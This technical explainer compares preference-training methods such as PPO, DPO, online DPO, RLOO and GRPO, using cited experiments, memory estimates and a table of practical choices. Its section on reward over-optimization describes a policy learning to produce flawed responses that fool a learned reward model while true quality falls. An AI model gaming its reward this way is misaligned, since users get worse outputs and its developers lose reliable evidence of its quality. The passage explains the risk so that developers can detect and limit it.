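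On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point.

The paper also reports a test on Llama 3 and states that DPO did better than PPO there. In its results table, however, two of the three PPO runs averaged higher than DPO, at 64.9 and 65.8 against 64.1. The third PPO run, with extra mathematics and coding prompts, scored 58.9.

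Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found much larger gaps. One experiment trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Separate evaluation models produced these results:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses (%) |
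|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.62 | 41.6 |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses from the dataset | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8 |
| DPO, four rounds with newly generated pairs | −2.96 | 99.9 |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5 |
| PPO after supervised training on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6 |

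Supervised training on the dataset's responses helped DPO because it moved the starting model closer to the text in the pairs. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe hurt helpfulness because only those pairs were labelled by helpfulness. New samples raised DPO's safety rate to match PPO's, but DPO remained less helpful.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. For each problem, the model could generate 1,000 programs and submit ten. The DPO model was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and it produced many meaningless code snippets. The PPO model was trained on its own programs, with test results as the reward. Because the two runs used different samples as well as different losses, we can't tell from this result which difference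 caused DPO's failure.

### Fresh samples or a different loss

Online DPO separates the two effects because it keeps the DPO loss and changes only where the pairs come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran the same kind of test with IPO's squared loss. They used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges to label four public datasets, then trained a smaller preference model on those labels. The online runs used the smaller model to label pairs from the current policy, while the offline runs trained directly on the original pairs.

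Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training generally gave better responses at the same divergence and reached a higher peak quality on all four datasets, although they tuned only the offline runs extensively. The gaps were largest for summarization and helpful dialogue.

They then saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, but shuffling them removed most of the benefit of online training on three of the four datasets. Both runs used the same pairs, so a wider variety of responses can't explain the difference. A pair was most useful when the policy was still likely to produce its two responses. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the samples need to be recent but don't have to come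 from the current policy.

Offline training barely improved the starting model even when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which was much better than the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

The loss had a smaller effect. When the researchers replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response of each pair, online training still did better on most datasets. With this loss, however, shuffled online pairs worked about as well as pairs in their original order. Losses that lower a response's probability seem more sensitive to stale samples, which is consistent with how negative weights behave on fixed data.

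In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with DPO on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia models. For the online version, they generated 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. They had trained the reward model on the same human comparisons as offline DPO. With the same loss, settings and number of gradient steps, online DPO produced summaries that GPT-4o preferred more often. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

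This is puzzling, because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. They suggest that the difference arises because a reward model can be easier to learn than a policy. Recognizing a good summary may take a simpler rule than writing one, so a network can learn the rule from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

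Several results fit this explanation. A separate reward model classified held-out comparisons more accurately than the reward implied by a DPO policy of the same size. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries nearly as well as larger ones, which is expected if judging summaries is easier than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimization easier.

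The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the main experiments behind it cover one task. Pairing the best with the worst of 25 responses also creates wider quality gaps than an ordinary dataset has, so part of the improvement may come from clearer pairs. Fresh samples also gave little initial benefit in one experiment, where the fixed comparisons came from the starting policy and GPT-4o was the judge. A first round of online DPO from that policy roughly matched offline DPO, and only a further round, on samples from the DPO-trained policy, improved on offline DPO.

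### How the losses compare when both get fresh samples

Lanchantin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of DPO with reward weighting. Their GRPO objective omits the divisions by standard deviation and response length, and they take one update per batch, so the method matches RLOO up to a constant factor, apart from a KL term. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics scored by a checker and, separately, on user requests scored by a reward model. The offline runs used responses from the starting model, so offline DPO was not disadvantaged by training on another model's text.

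The semi-online runs sent the latest parameters to the generating software only every few steps. The table gives percent accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4. Online DPO and GRPO share a range for mathematics because their results differed by less than a point.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
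| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.1–58.7 | 38.8–39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1–58.7 | 38.8–39.6 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Moving from offline to semi-online DPO added three to five points on mathematics, while replacing online DPO with GRPO made almost no difference. On chat, online DPO clearly led on AlpacaEval 2, but GRPO led 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, so neither loss is clearly better.

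The result for updates every 100 steps is useful in practice because generation can run in large parallel batches between updates, and DPO needs no importance ratios to train on those samples. The experiments did not include GRPO on equally old samples, so they don't show that DPO tolerates delay better than GRPO.

Earlier results on code were much worse for iterative DPO. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming dataset, Xu and colleagues reported success rates of 38.6% after supervised training, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO, with five attempts per problem. Their base model generated only five programs for each problem, and if all five failed, the team used a correct program from the dataset as the preferred response. Many pairs may therefore have contained a correct program from the dataset and a failed one from the model, which DPO could tell apart by style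 rather than correctness. That could explain the difference from the later mathematics results, but nobody has tested it directly.

Online training can also follow DPO, as it did for the summaries. Choi and colleagues measured the variance of reinforcement learning updates on OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open Olmo checkpoint that had also been trained with DPO first. Offline DPO gives an initial improvement with little compute, and the online stage can then correct errors that appear only in the model's new responses.

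### How long the responses are

For short answers, a group baseline is usually enough. On long reasoning traces, a value model can be worth the extra memory, since VC-PPO outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics. But plain PPO collapsed on the same kind of task, so long traces call for a carefully trained value model rather than standard PPO.

Response length affects DPO because its margin sums log-ratios over all tokens. Suppose training has created an average difference of 0.01 per token between the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and β is 0.1. For responses of 50 tokens, the margin is 0.05, and the pair keeps about 97% of its initial weight. For responses of 5,000 tokens, the margin is 5, and the weight falls to about 1% of its initial value. DPO therefore almost stops learning from a long pair after a much smaller change per token than it would for a short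 pair.

A smaller β delays this but also weakens the pull toward the reference model. Ivison and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for DPO and chose 0.01. There is little evidence for DPO on reasoning traces of many thousands of tokens, since the mathematics comparison above used an ordinary instruction-following model.

### How far the reward can be trusted

A reward model makes errors, and training looks for responses with high scores whether or not they deserve them. This is reward over-optimization: the learned reward continues to rise while the quality that people care about falls. A small example shows how it happens. Suppose the reference model produces three kinds of response:

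- ordinary ones, with probability 0.899 and a true and learned reward of 0
- good ones, with probability 0.1 and a true and learned reward of 1
- flawed ones that fool the reward model, with probability 0.001, a true reward of −2 and a learned reward of 3

The best policy for the learned reward then gives these averages:

| β | Probability of a flawed response | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
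| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.962 | 2.92 | −1.89 |

At first the policy mostly learns to produce more good responses, because the flawed responses that the reward model overrates are rare. With a weaker penalty, the flawed responses' higher score outweighs their low starting probability. The reward model would look nearly perfect on a random sample from the reference model, since only one response in 1,000 exposes its error.

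A more effective optimizer can make the outcome worse because it reaches the flawed responses favored by the learned reward in fewer steps. If PPO stalls at a learned reward of 0.28 while RLOO reaches 0.95, PPO's policy is better as measured by the true reward. A higher training reward is therefore not evidence that a method is better.

DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, both online and offline. Xu and colleagues prove that, assuming exact optimization, any policy PPO can reach using a reward model fitted to a set of comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss on those comparisons. DPO can also reach other solutions that favour responses missing from the data. In a test with eight possible responses per prompt, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11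 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept it low.

A KL penalty limits the damage, but it measures only how far the policy has moved, not whether its responses are good. The best β therefore depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues found that overall performance dropped sharply at low β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, whereas a 70-billion-parameter one could be used with a weaker penalty. They used a β of 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.0325 for the larger.

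Early stopping also limits the distance, but the best time to stop depends on the benchmark. In a PPO run over three passes through the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising. Performance on IFEval, a test of exact instructions such as word limits, peaked halfway through the first pass, and GSM8K accuracy peaked at the end of it. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 judge, and the reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the benchmark and the reward model shared some errors. The large chat gains in the online DPO comparison should be treated with similar caution, because they were measured by model judges and the checkpoints were selected using a reward model.

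A developer should therefore decide when to stop training by using evidence other than the reward, such as human ratings, tasks with known answers or a different kind of judge. Without such evidence, using a strong KL penalty and a short run is safer than trying to reach the highest reward.

### Memory, time and engineering

By the same estimate as for PPO earlier, models of 7 billion parameters need roughly this much memory:

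| Method | Models in memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, with reference log-likelihoods computed in advance | Policy | 112 GB |
| RLOO with a checker and no KL penalty | Policy | 112 GB |
| RLOO with a reward model and KL penalty | Policy, reward model, reference | 140 GB |
| PPO with a reward model and KL penalty | Policy, value model, reward model, reference | 252 GB |

These figures leave out working memory and the extra copy of the policy that many systems keep for fast generation.

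PPO takes longer than DPO mainly because it generates samples during training. For a model with 13 billion parameters and about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, Ivison and colleagues report nine hours for DPO and three days for PPO, plus about ten hours to train the reward model. They used groups of 128 or 256 TPU chips, so the ratio between these times is approximate. Generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time. On such a system, removing the value model would save a lot of memory but little time.

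Generating larger batches cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12 and lowered its average score from 61.7 to 61.1. Faster generation software has also reduced the share of GPUs needed for generation. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and only eight for generation in their single-task runs.

PPO also takes more tuning. On introductory APPS problems, Xu and colleagues' basic PPO setup lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A team without time for such tests could easily conclude that PPO doesn't work. Offline DPO has fewer parts that can fail, although likelihood displacement can still ruin a run even when the loss looks normal.

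### Mathematics problems with a checker

Suppose a developer has 50,000 problems with known answers and a model that solves some of them. RLOO or GRPO is the natural choice because the model can generate new attempts, and the reward is easy to compute and fairly reliable. If the checker is sound, the developer can leave out the KL penalty.

The developer should first examine the problems. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option without useful reasoning, and proofs, because matching a final answer can't verify them. They also used software that recognizes equivalent answers, such as 2/4 and 0.5. The developer should then sample several attempts at each problem and start with the problems the model solves only sometimes. If the model solves almost none, the developer has to begin with supervised training on worked solutions.

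Semi-online DPO is a reasonable alternative if generation and training run on separate machines with long delays. The CodeContests result suggests that DPO on a fixed set of solutions written by other people is a poor choice. PPO becomes attractive if the solutions run to thousands of tokens and the team has the resources to pretrain the value model.

If the model must also remain helpful in conversation, one training run can use a checker to score mathematics answers and a reward model to score responses to other requests. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on both kinds of task gave better average results across them than training on only one.

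### A fixed file of human comparisons

Suppose the developer has 60,000 pairs of responses labeled with human preferences and can't collect more. If the model can't generate responses during training, DPO is the obvious starting point. Reward weighting would first need a reward model to score the existing responses, and PPO is designed to learn from responses the model generates as it trains.

If another model wrote the responses in the file, the developer should first fine-tune on the good ones. In the SafeRLHF experiment, supervised training on the dataset's safe responses raised the rate of safe answers by 16 points. The developer should also check pairs of very similar responses for likelihood displacement. To decide when to stop training, the developer can have people or an independent judge rate the model's new responses to held-out prompts.

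If sampling is possible, the same file can also train a reward model. The developer can run DPO first, generate new responses with the resulting policy, rank them with the reward model and train again with online DPO or RLOO. The summarization results suggest that this can improve the policy further without new labels. It makes most sense when good responses are easier to recognize than to write, and when the reward model's rankings still match human judgments of the new policy's output. If they don't match, more online training will only exploit the reward model's errors.

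The advice changes if the developer still has money for labels. Han and colleagues note that annotation teams often prefer to receive comparisons in one batch, so the developer has to choose the pairs before any preferences arrive. Their method for selecting informative pairs suits this case.

### Logged responses with star ratings

A deployed assistant may have a log of responses, each rated from one to five stars. The ratings provide a numerical reward, but there is usually only one response per prompt, so neither DPO nor a group baseline applies directly. Pairing a five-star response to an easy question with a two-star response to a hard one would mostly teach the model about the questions.

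Raw star ratings also make poor weights because users rate differently. Suppose one user gives 4.6 stars on average and another gives 3.1. A four-star rating is below average for the first user and above average for the second. With exponential weights, β = 1 and each user's average as the baseline, a response rated four stars gets a weight of exp(−0.6) = 0.55 if the first user rated it and exp(0.9) = 2.46 if the second did. Using a learned prediction of the rating from the user and the prompt as the baseline would also correct for hard questions.

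Weighted fitting with these values is a safe first method, and filtering for highly rated responses is even simpler. Both keep the policy close to the logged responses. KTO can also learn from poorly rated responses if the developer divides the ratings into good and bad. If the log includes the original token probabilities, the developer can also use TOPR, which learned from failures without collapsing when trained on fixed mathematics data. But its tests scored responses by correctness rather than user ratings, and a user may give one star because of a slow connection or because they disliked a correct answer.

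To go further, the developer can train a reward model to predict the adjusted ratings, then use RLOO to train the language model on fresh responses scored by the reward model. Ratings come only from users who chose to give them, so the reward model may favor responses that an unrepresentative group likes. The developer can check for this before a long training run with a small set of comparisons from other users.

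### Conditions and choices

| Condition | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable checker, and the model sometimes succeeds | RLOO or GRPO | Answers that pass the check for the wrong reason |
| The same, but new parameters reach the generator slowly | Semi-online DPO | Few tests beyond mathematics and chat |
| Reliable checker, very long responses, ample memory | PPO with a pretrained value model | A badly trained value model, which can be worse than none |
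| Comparisons only, no sampling | DPO | Displacement, and responses missing from the data |
| Comparisons only, sampling possible | DPO, then online DPO or RLOO with a reward model | Over-optimization of the reward model |
| Single rated responses, no sampling | Weighted fitting, filtering or KTO | Biased ratings, and little improvement beyond the data |
| Learned reward that people have not checked on new outputs | A short run with a strong KL penalty | Rising scores that hide falling quality |
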